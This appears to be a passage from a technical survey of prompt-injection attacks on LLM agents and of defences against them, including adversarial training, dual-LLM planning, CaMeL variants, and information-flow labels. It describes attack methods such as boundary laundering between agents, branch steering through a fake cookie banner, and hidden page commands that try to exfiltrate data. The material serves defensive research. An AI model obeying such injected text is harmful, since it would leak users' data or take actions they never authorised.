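Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test twelve defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, a model trained with SecAlign++. StruQ and SecAlign train models on injections made from templates, which probably helps explain why an attacker who could search for new wording got past them. The obvious remedy is to train on a much larger and more varied set of attacks. Writing these by hand takes too long, so developers train one language model to attack another and keep every injection that works.

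He and colleagues tested whether training a model on injections from a more successful attacker gives it a better defence. They ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user and injection tasks from AgentDyn. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 per cent of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested each copy on 40 cases from AgentDojo, using three attacks it had not seen. Two of the attacks revised their injections over about 250 attempts per case.

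For each copy, the table gives the highest of the three attack success rates and the share of ordinary tasks it completed when nobody attacked, both in per cent. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9 per cent of these tasks and Llama-3.1-8B 40.2 per cent.

| Model and method | Attack success, RL-Hammer data | Attack success, PISmith data | Tasks done, RL-Hammer data | Tasks done, PISmith data |
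|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 54.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0 | 12.5 | 49.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 16.5 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported this as agents becoming easier to hijack in three of four tests after training on a larger set of attacks. The comparison is with agents trained on the smaller set, not with the untrained model. Zorz also notes that He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because simple attacks already succeeded in them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

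The result is also weaker than "three of four" suggests. In the first row, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 cases with PISmith's data and 11 with RL-Hammer's, but in each of the other rows the difference is only one or two cases. The experiment does show that a large number of successful attacks is poor evidence of good training data. It does not show what happens when a developer adds more attacks from the same tool, because the two collections came from different tools. Some of the attack success rates may also be low because the agents had become less capable. The fine-tuned Llama models completed only about one in six ordinary tasks, so they may often have failed to complete the attacker's tasks too.

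He and colleagues think the attackers found a few tricks and reused them. An attacker rewarded for every success has little to gain from looking for a second method once it has one that works. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include a bonus for variety, but only in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker could earn the bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

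To test this explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to a small dictionary of strategies. They scored from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. With RL-Hammer's injections, the score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. With PISmith's, it stopped improving after the first two rounds. The attacker that He and colleagues built, which earns an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy missing from the dictionary, reached 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models. These scores measure variety only roughly, because another language model produced them and the unfamiliar attacks all came from one family.

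He and colleagues then trained agents on the more varied attacks, with feedback on individual tokens as well as whole attempts. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average against both small models. Attacks that adapted over about 250 attempts succeeded in 0 to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult cases, depending on the model. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before training. This is the best evidence so far that training can protect agents when the attacker adapts. But in the comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer, the model rewriting the injections had only about 4 billion parameters, and a more capable attacker might find strategies that none of these tools found.

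### What current models score

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learned by self-play. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of the test environment from a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, while human attackers did so in 13 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model trained on such attacks and released in September. In OpenAI's internal test, based on GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, against 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 99.99 per cent on direct attacks by users.

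The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions, covering programming, tool use and control of a computer. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of at least one success, down from 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. People entered these competitions by April, months before Astra's release, so they could not have adapted their attacks to the finished model.

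Astra's failure rate was about an eighteenth of its predecessor's in OpenAI's test, but only about a third in Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's use of 15 attempts explains little of this difference. If the attempts were independent, its figures would correspond to 2.1 per cent per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6 per cent for Astra, which is still only a 3.5-fold reduction. A likely reason for the difference is that Astra had trained against GPT-Red's style of attack, so OpenAI's internal test was closer to its training.

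OpenAI also sells a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports scores of 97.13 per cent for Sol and 95.80 per cent for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, citing a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. The card plots these scores on a chart, but its text gives no number for either model. The card also says that both models improved substantially on their predecessors, but a score of 95.80 per cent would mean that Luna fails on 4.20 per cent of indirect attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed on 2.94 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Either the test changed or the reported figure for Luna is wrong, so Sol's 97.13 per cent is also uncertain.

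Developers report these results in ways that are hard to compare. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures about earlier models and found that only Anthropic had published how attack success grows with repeated attempts. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent with 200. That model is several versions old, but the growth matters more here than the exact rates, because a single average doesn't show it.

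### A hundred hostile messages

Suppose that GPT-6 Sol does fail on 2.87 per cent of hostile items, and that Ines's assistant runs on it and reads 100 of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that it resists every one is

0.9713¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.054

so the chance of at least one failure is about 95 per cent. It passes one half after only 24 items. At Astra's failure rate of 0.21 per cent, 100 items give a 19 per cent chance, and it takes about 330 to pass one half.

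Independence is a strong assumption, and the calculation fails when something makes the hostile items succeed or fail together. Suppose the assistant is vulnerable during one task in twenty, when each hostile item succeeds 57.4 per cent of the time, and is never vulnerable otherwise. Each item still succeeds 2.87 per cent of the time on average, but 100 items read during a single task have only a 5 per cent chance of causing a failure. Differences in quality between attacks do not by themselves invalidate the calculation. If 2.87 per cent of attacks always worked and the rest never did, 100 attacks chosen at random would still include a working one about 95 per cent of the time.

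Repeated attacks on the same scenario do show this kind of dependence, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5 in the first section. If the attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 had been independent, 8 would have been enough to reach the 78.6 per cent that Anthropic measured after 200. Messages from 100 unrelated strangers in a mailbox may be closer to independent, since each stranger tries something different. But the same model reads them all, with the same system prompt and the same request from Ines.

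Dependence between attempts can also increase the risk. An attacker who sees one attempt fail can improve the next. A successful injection leaves the agent's own bad actions in its context, which may make the agent more likely to continue in the same way, as the models that inherited a drifting investment fund did.

### Benchmark attacks and ordinary hostile text

The 2.87 per cent rate was measured on attacks from a benchmark, and TechRepublic cautions that such rates are not the probability of a breach in real use. Ordinary hostile text may be easier to resist, because GPT-Red searches hard for injections that work, while much of the hidden text on live websites is probably cruder and not aimed at any particular model.

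A model that does well on a benchmark can also fail when hostile text takes an unfamiliar form. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing a browsing task came across a simulated message board, apparently used by other AI agents, with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 96 per cent of the injections in the internal test, followed the posts in 52 per cent of cases. GPT-6 Sol did so in 11 per cent, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to how often it would happen in practice.

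The number of hostile items matters as much as the failure rate. If one email in a thousand contained an injection and Ines received 100 emails a day, her assistant would take nearly three years to read 100 injections. A company with a thousand such assistants would read that many in a day. If all of them run on the same model, an attacker who finds one message that works can send it to every assistant, so the failures will be far from independent.

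## Keeping the planning model away from untrusted text

In the agents described so far, the model that reads strangers' text also chooses the actions, so each hostile email has some chance of changing them. A builder can instead use two models, one that plans the actions without seeing untrusted text and another that reads that text. Hostile text then cannot add an action to the plan, however the attacker words it. It can still corrupt the information the actions use, and the agent is less able to adapt its plan to what it finds.

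### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with three parts. A privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, runs the tools and moves data around. It stores untrusted text in variables and tells the planner only their names. Ines's request would go like this:

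1. The controller gives the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for this week's emails about the conference. The controller fetches them, stores them as $EMAILS and reports only that $EMAILS exists.
3. The planner asks for the pages that the emails link to. The controller finds the links, opens them and stores the text as $PAGES.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise $EMAILS and $PAGES and name the cheapest room near the venue. The controller puts the real text into this prompt and stores the answer as $SUMMARY.
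5. The planner asks to send $SUMMARY to Maria. The controller takes the address from Ines's contacts, inserts the text and sends the email.

Suppose a hotel page contains a hidden command to send Ines's invoices to an outside address. The quarantined model reads the command in step 4 and may try to obey it, but it can only write text into $SUMMARY. The planner's input is the same as it would have been without the command, so the command cannot make it call a different tool. The pattern therefore keeps untrusted text from influencing which actions the assistant takes, but not what those actions contain. The quarantined model could fill the summary with false prices, or with private details from an email that Maria was not meant to see.

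In step 3, the controller should find the links with ordinary code rather than the quarantined model. Otherwise, a hostile email could make the model write a web address containing text from Ines's other emails, and opening that address would send the text to the attacker. Willison says a model that reads both private and untrusted text should not produce such links.

Willison calls the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner defeats it. It also fails if Ines pastes a stranger's words into her request.

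### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including Willison's. All aim to ensure that untrusted input cannot trigger a harmful action after an agent has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any step that depends on a result, and any action not on the list | Nothing through the results |
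| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Changing the plan after reading | Alter what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Details that do not fit the answer format, and reading documents together | Get its own document misclassified |
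| Dual LLM | The planner handles variables that a quarantined model fills | Planning based on what the text says | Corrupt the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, which may call quarantined models | Responding to anything the program does not anticipate | Corrupt the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Use of the user's exact words in later steps | Inject through the data that remains |

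Context minimisation is for cases where the user is the attacker. For example, a customer may ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to talk it into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the system then deletes the customer's message so that it cannot influence how the chatbot presents the price.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. They are more optimistic about email assistants, because they expect the choice and order of actions will rarely need to depend on untrusted text. Fixing the plan in advance should therefore do little to limit what the assistant can do. This holds for Ines's summary, but not for her request to carry out Maria's to-do list, where the actions depend on what the list says.

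### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends it, describes how it works. The planner reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For Ines, the program might look like this:

```
emails = search_mail("Lisbon conference", days=7)
pages = [open_page(link) for link in links_in(emails)]
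summary = quarantined_model("Summarise; name the cheapest room near the venue", emails, pages)
send_email(to=contact("Maria"), body=summary)
```

A second program, the interpreter, runs this code and makes the tool calls. To protect the contents of those calls, it records every value's sources and permitted readers. The sources of `summary` include everyone who wrote the emails and hotel pages, and its permitted readers are the people who may read all of that text.

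Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their records, then allows or denies it. One policy lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from the user. Another could stop the agent from emailing private data to anyone who is not a permitted reader. That policy would keep the hotel summary from leaking a confidential email to Maria, but it would also block the summary Ines asked for if the conference organisers had written only to her.

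### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL discovers that a call is forbidden only when it reaches that call, by which time it may have carried out half of the plan. CaMeLoT checks the plan first. It translates the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and what can happen next. It also marks which tool each point calls and whether untrusted data could have determined the arguments. A program called a model checker then tests rules such as

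AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", so this rule forbids the plan from sending money when untrusted data may have determined the recipient or the amount. AF means "eventually, on every path", so for Ines's request, AF(call_send_email) would require every run of the plan to send an email. CaMeL's policies cannot easily express this requirement, because an agent that does nothing never makes a forbidden call. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that breaks it, and the planner tries to repair the plan.

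Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six depend on facts available only when the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file. The team then compared the two systems on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, so every blocked plan was for a legitimate task. Under both systems, 42 tasks succeeded, 22 had plans that were allowed but failed to do what the user wanted, and 17 were blocked. The systems disagreed on the remaining 16. In total, CaMeL completed 49 tasks, and CaMeLoT's check alone would have allowed 51 to succeed.

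Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that responds to security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT can check but not how often the extra checks would matter. Most of the plans were unsafe even without an attacker, for example because they disconnected a computer before anyone had approved it.

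CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, which brings it closer to checking whether a plan serves the principal's goal. In 85 of the 97 tasks, a language model identified exactly which actions with side effects the request required. Such a rule can confirm that the assistant will email Maria, but not that the email will name the right hotel.

### Several agents

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of agents that give each other work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, an agent that searched a database of job applicants, and an agent that sent messages. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing the applicants. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

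The coordinator's planner never received this instruction. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it to Julie, and the messaging agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user. Its planner received the injected instruction as trusted text and also planned an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

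They prove that in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, there is some request for which that data can change an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask agents to return results and pass them on.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, separates each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables, and the receiving planner reads only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. In the example, the messaging agent's planner would read only an instruction to send the contents of a variable to Julie.

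Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and a guarantee about the plan matters more against an attacker who adapts.

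Agents complete fewer tasks under this guarantee. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. The current software also does not fully enforce the guarantee, because the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted when an untrusted condition determined it. As a result, it may fail to reject some instructions that it should.

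### Tasks that depend on the data

Most of the tasks that CaMeL agents failed in these tests went wrong because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define which tasks allow this. Let d be the data that the agent's tools can reach, such as the contents of a mailbox, and let D be the set of all the forms this data might take. ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that complete task t when the data is d. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all the data in D:

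⋂_{d∈D} ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅

Otherwise it is data-dependent. Queries to the model do not count as actions here, and a call that passes a variable along must count as the same call whatever the variable contains.

"Summarise my three latest emails and send the summary to Maria" is data-independent, since the same calls work for every mailbox. "Do the things on Maria's list" is data-dependent, because the calls depend on whether the list contains, for example, a restaurant to book or a taxi to cancel.

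A planner that sees no data can reliably complete only data-independent tasks. It has to choose a sequence of calls without knowing what the mailbox contains. A task is data-independent if a single sequence completes it for every possible mailbox, so for a data-dependent task, any sequence the planner chooses will fail for at least one mailbox. A more capable planner would have the same problem, because its input lacks the information it needs.

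Costa and colleagues classified only 5 per cent of the office tasks in AgentDojo as data-dependent, which supports Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' optimism about email. The figure was 10 per cent for travel, but 44 per cent for banking and 43 per cent for Slack. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues also tested a planner that kept all untrusted text in variables and had no quarantined model to read it. By their count no attack succeeded, but with GPT-4o the planner completed only 38 per cent of the Slack tasks, compared with 93 per cent for an ordinary agent.

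### Branches and fixed answers

A program can contain branches, so it can do more than a fixed sequence of calls. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks an assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the program passes to the calendar. The emails therefore contribute only one bit to the choice of actions. The quarantined model could also choose from a fixed list, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or sending an out-of-office reply. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' own system, lets its planner read restricted answers of this kind.

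This approach works when the planner can list the possibilities in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner must prepare for login pages, cookie banners and failed clicks without seeing the screen. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. About half of the steps in the computer-use plans were fallbacks that did not run.

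Foerster and colleagues report that isolating the planner keeps up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models when the agent is allowed five attempts per task. An unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. With the isolated planner, it completed 62 of those tasks within five attempts, but only 31, or 28 per cent, on the first. Foerster and colleagues conclude that many tasks depend less on data than they appear to, since a planner can often anticipate what the agent will find.

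A plan made without seeing the untrusted text may not allow for important information that nobody anticipated. For example, a plan to summarise hotels will have no branch for a stranger's warning that the conference's payment page is fake. The quarantined model might include the warning in its summary, but the summary goes to Maria, and Ines is about to pay. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a similar failure without any attacker. When an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for different ones, and the program that had called it continued as normal.

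### When the quarantined model is deceived

The essay *"Disregard that!" attacks* argues that adding a second model doesn't help. An attacker who tricks the first model can make it write text that tricks the second. Requiring a structured format doesn't help either if the format includes a free-text field, because the attacker can put the injection there.

This is correct for any design in which one model reads what the other wrote, as in boundary laundering. It does not apply to a planner that receives only a variable's name, because the planner never reads the attacker's text. A yes-or-no answer also cannot carry an instruction, and the controller can reject any answer not on the permitted list.

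However, the attacker may not need to deceive the planner. In the hotel example, a hostile page could make the quarantined model name the attacker's hotel as the cheapest, and the program would send that answer to Maria. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. A corrupted summary could also contain a new injection aimed at Maria's own assistant, which may lack this protection.

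A false answer can also send the program down the wrong branch, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan already included a step for dismissing such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website, even though the attacker had not added any action to the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the answer, but found attacks that defeated both defences.

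*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how much isolating the planner helps against attacks like this. In 74 test cases, the attacks succeeded 67 times against an ordinary agent and 65 times against one with an isolated planner. The isolated version did not use CaMeL's policies, which are hard to apply to clicks because the same click can open a preview or confirm a payment.

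Zingrillo and colleagues' system, COBRA, checks the web requests and tool calls that clicks produce. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the planner limits which sites each branch may contact, which operations it may perform and which values it may send. If the task needs a value that no trusted source can supply, such as a delivery address, COBRA is meant to ask the user. In their tests, none of 199 attacks succeeded, and COBRA completed 97 per cent as many ordinary tasks as the isolated planner without limits.

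The same team designed the attacks and the defence, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The planner can also write the wrong limits. The researchers checked 30 cases by hand and found errors in two, one of which allowed an operation the user had not authorised. The limits also need to be detailed. On WASP, restricting the agent to approved sites stopped none of the 14 attacks that performed an unauthorised operation on an approved site. COBRA stopped all 14 when it also had a description of the operations each site offered.

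Even correct limits can cover only what appears in a request. Zingrillo and colleagues note that a checkout request may contain an item's number but not its price. The agent then has to read the price from the page, where an advertisement or review could imitate it. COBRA also cannot judge the meaning of free text or establish whether the condition that selected a branch was true. Suppose that Ines asks the assistant to book the cheapest room within a kilometre of the venue, and a hotel five kilometres away gives a false distance. The assistant could book the wrong room while using a permitted site, paying a permitted price and following a branch that the planner wrote for this purpose.

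## Tracking where data came from and what it may influence

CaMeL's records of each value's sources and permitted readers are a form of information-flow control. This method dates from the 1970s. A program labels data by trust and secrecy, carries the labels along as the data moves, and checks them before each action. The checks rely on where data came from, so the program doesn't have to recognise attacks. Builders can also use labels with a planner that reads some untrusted text, which lets the agent do more than it could if the planner were completely separated from that text.

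### Labels and the join rule

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or altered some data. The simplest integrity labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A secrecy label records who may read the data, and the simplest are public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high).

Dorothy Denning's lattice model of 1976 puts such labels in order. If a ⊑ b, data with label a may flow to a place with label b. So T ⊑ U, because trusted data can safely go wherever untrusted data can, and L ⊑ H, because public data can go wherever secrets can. In a lattice, any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above both. Anything computed from x and y gets the join of their labels:

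ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Since T ⊔ U = U, anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, however much trusted data went into it.

*SPA* (2026) describes a label-tracking system for agents that work across many requests, and traces the two kinds of label to two older models. The Bell–LaPadula model keeps secrets from reaching people without permission to read them. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model protects integrity by keeping unreliable data from reaching things that must be reliable. Narisetty and colleagues apply Biba's two rules to agents. A program that reads data of lower integrity drops to that level, and it may not write to anything above its own level. Under these rules, an assistant that has read a stranger's email can no longer pay a bill.

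Labels can also be sets of people. Suppose Ines, Maria and their colleague Tom may read one email, while Ines, Tom and the conference organisers may read another. The join for readers is the intersection of the two sets, so only Ines and Tom may read a summary of both emails. The join for possible writers is the union, because anyone who could have written either email could have influenced the summary.

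### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

The strongest guarantee one could want from labels is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It means that a protected output does not depend at all on a given class of inputs. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data that an agent can reach. For secrets, noninterference requires

d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ O(d₁) = O(d₂)

If the two versions differ only in their secrets, then O, everything an outsider can observe, must be the same. For actions, it requires

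d₁ =_T d₂ ⇒ A(d₁) = A(d₂)

If the two versions differ only in their untrusted text, the agent's sequence of consequential actions, A, must be the same in both. For a model that chooses its words at random, one would compare probabilities instead. This second requirement would stop every injection that works by changing an action. It would also stop the assistant from booking the cheapest hotel, because that choice depends on prices that strangers wrote.

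Costa and colleagues reject noninterference for secrets as too restrictive. An agent that had called any tool that might read a secret could no longer call any tool with effects the public might see. Their system, FIDES, guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take one run of the agent, and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on the data. Explicit secrecy requires, for every run starting from any d₁,

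d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

If the agent takes the same steps, changing the secrets must not change anything public. But the secrets may still influence which steps the agent takes.

Suppose the assistant has read a confidential letter about a merger and has two public web addresses stored from an earlier search. It opens the first page if the merger is going ahead and the second if it is not. Neither call sends out secret data, but someone who runs both websites can tell from which page it opens whether the merger is going ahead. Explicit secrecy allows this indirect leak and also ignores leaks through timing. Relative security weakens noninterference in a different way, by comparing an agent with the same agent ignoring injected instructions.

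### The labelled agent loop

FIDES adds labels to the ordinary exchange between a model and the program around it:

1. The program labels the system prompt and the user's request trusted and public.
2. Each tool result arrives with a label. If the program adds it to the context, the context's new label is the join of its old label and the result's.
3. The model's output, including any tool call, gets the label of the whole context, because the program cannot tell which parts influenced it.
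4. Before running a call, the program compares its labels with the policy for that tool.
5. The result of the call gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data the tool read.

There are two basic kinds of policy, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls trusted action and permitted flow. Trusted action allows a call only if the model chose it in a trusted context and any sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, are also trusted. Permitted flow allows a call to send data only if every recipient may read that data. Calls to most consequential tools must satisfy trusted action, while calls to a tool that sends data out need to satisfy only one of the two policies.

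Permitted flow alone limits the damage from prompt injection by keeping data from people who aren't allowed to read it, but it doesn't prevent the injection, since untrusted text may have led the model to make the call. Trusted action alone lets the agent send private data to someone new, but only when no untrusted text influenced the decision, so the user presumably wanted it sent.

FIDES also uses the dual-LLM pattern's variables and quarantined model. It hides a tool result in a variable only if adding the result would raise the label of the context, so the planner can still read trusted results directly. The planner can also inspect a variable, which adds its contents to the context and makes the context untrusted from then on. FIDES labels the quarantined model's answers with their type as well as their origin, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free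 text.

### One email task

Suppose Ines asks the assistant to summarise two emails and send the summary to Maria. The organisers sent the first email only to Ines, and Tom sent the second to Ines and Maria, so only Ines may read both. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent that tracks labels.

| Step | Ordinary agent with labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Ines makes her request | Context is trusted and public | Context is trusted and public |
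| The agent fetches the emails | Context becomes untrusted, for Ines only | Emails go into variables, and context stays trusted and public |
| A model writes the summary | The planner writes it: untrusted, for Ines only | The quarantined model writes it into a variable: untrusted, for Ines only |
| The agent tries to email Maria | Trusted action and permitted flow both fail, so the program blocks the call | Trusted action holds, so the program sends the email |

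The ordinary agent fails even if both emails are harmless. FIDES succeeds because the planner chose to write to Maria before any stranger's text could affect that choice, and her address came from Ines's contacts. The summary is untrusted, but the policy allows untrusted text in a message body.

FIDES sends Maria information from an email that Maria had no permission to read. This is usually what Ines wants, since Ines asked for the summary. Requiring permitted flow as well would prevent the disclosure, but it would block the whole summary, as CaMeL's policy on readers would.

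### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested these agents on AgentDojo using GPT-4o and one type of fixed attack. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack and the number of attacks they counted as successful.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
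| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped all attacks on both agents, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. With checks, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and 16 points more when both used the reasoning model o1. The ordinary agent did better on travel tasks, partly because many travel tools require only permitted flow, so an untrusted context did not block them. GPT-4o also often used FIDES's variables badly. Without checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting a variable and then following instructions it contained.

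The zeros depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, and more against the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues examined these cases by hand and rejected them. In some, the benchmark had counted a call that the policy blocked. In others, the attack caused an action that the policy allows, such as sending a Slack message without a link, or changed the agent's text without changing its actions. A broader definition of success would include some of those.

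The zeros also depend on the labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of field untrusted if any AgentDojo injection appeared in it. The experiment therefore tests whether the program enforces labels correctly, not whether a builder would choose the right ones without knowing the attacks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions from the model but showed it the amounts, which were labelled trusted. The model judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, but an outsider who can pay into the account can trigger the change by sending a large amount.

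### Label creep and endorsement

The join works like a maximum, so one sentence from a stranger gives the context the same label as 100,000 words from strangers. The share of hostile text therefore doesn't affect the label, though it may affect a language model. The planner can handle any amount of untrusted text stored in variables, but once it reads a single sentence of it, the trusted-action policy blocks every consequential call for the rest of the task.

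Labels also never fall by themselves, so restrictions accumulate as data passes between agents and tools. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem, known as label creep, in a simulator, varying the number of agents, how they were connected and which tools each one held. Some features of the network correlated very strongly with the loss of usefulness, with absolute correlations of up to 0.96. Better layouts reduced the loss but could not eliminate it, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to lower labels.

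Lowering a secrecy label is called declassification, and deciding to treat untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. If Ines endorses Maria's to-do list, the planner can read and act on it while the planner's context stays trusted. Endorsement makes data-dependent tasks possible again, but an attacker must not be able to cause it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents that prevents this with a rule. If untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement, the result stays untrusted. Endorsement in this language also cannot make secret data public.

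A program could endorse data automatically, for example by marking a document as trusted after an injection classifier has passed it. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. If an attack fooled the classifier, every later check would treat it as trusted. Asking a person is safer but takes that person's time.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

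Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES, so that an agent has to interrupt its user less often. FIDES does not give its planner the policies, so the planner may inspect a variable unnecessarily and block its own next step. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. Before inspecting a variable, the planner must give a reason and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

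Suppose Maria's list has ten items and each requires a consequential call. If the planner reads the list without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and Ines has to approve all ten calls. If she endorses the email first, the agent can make them after one interruption. The planner can skip the endorsement when it only needs to read something out to the user, because no consequential call will follow. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent for secrecy. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to share private data depends too much on the situation, so the user should approve each call that would share it.

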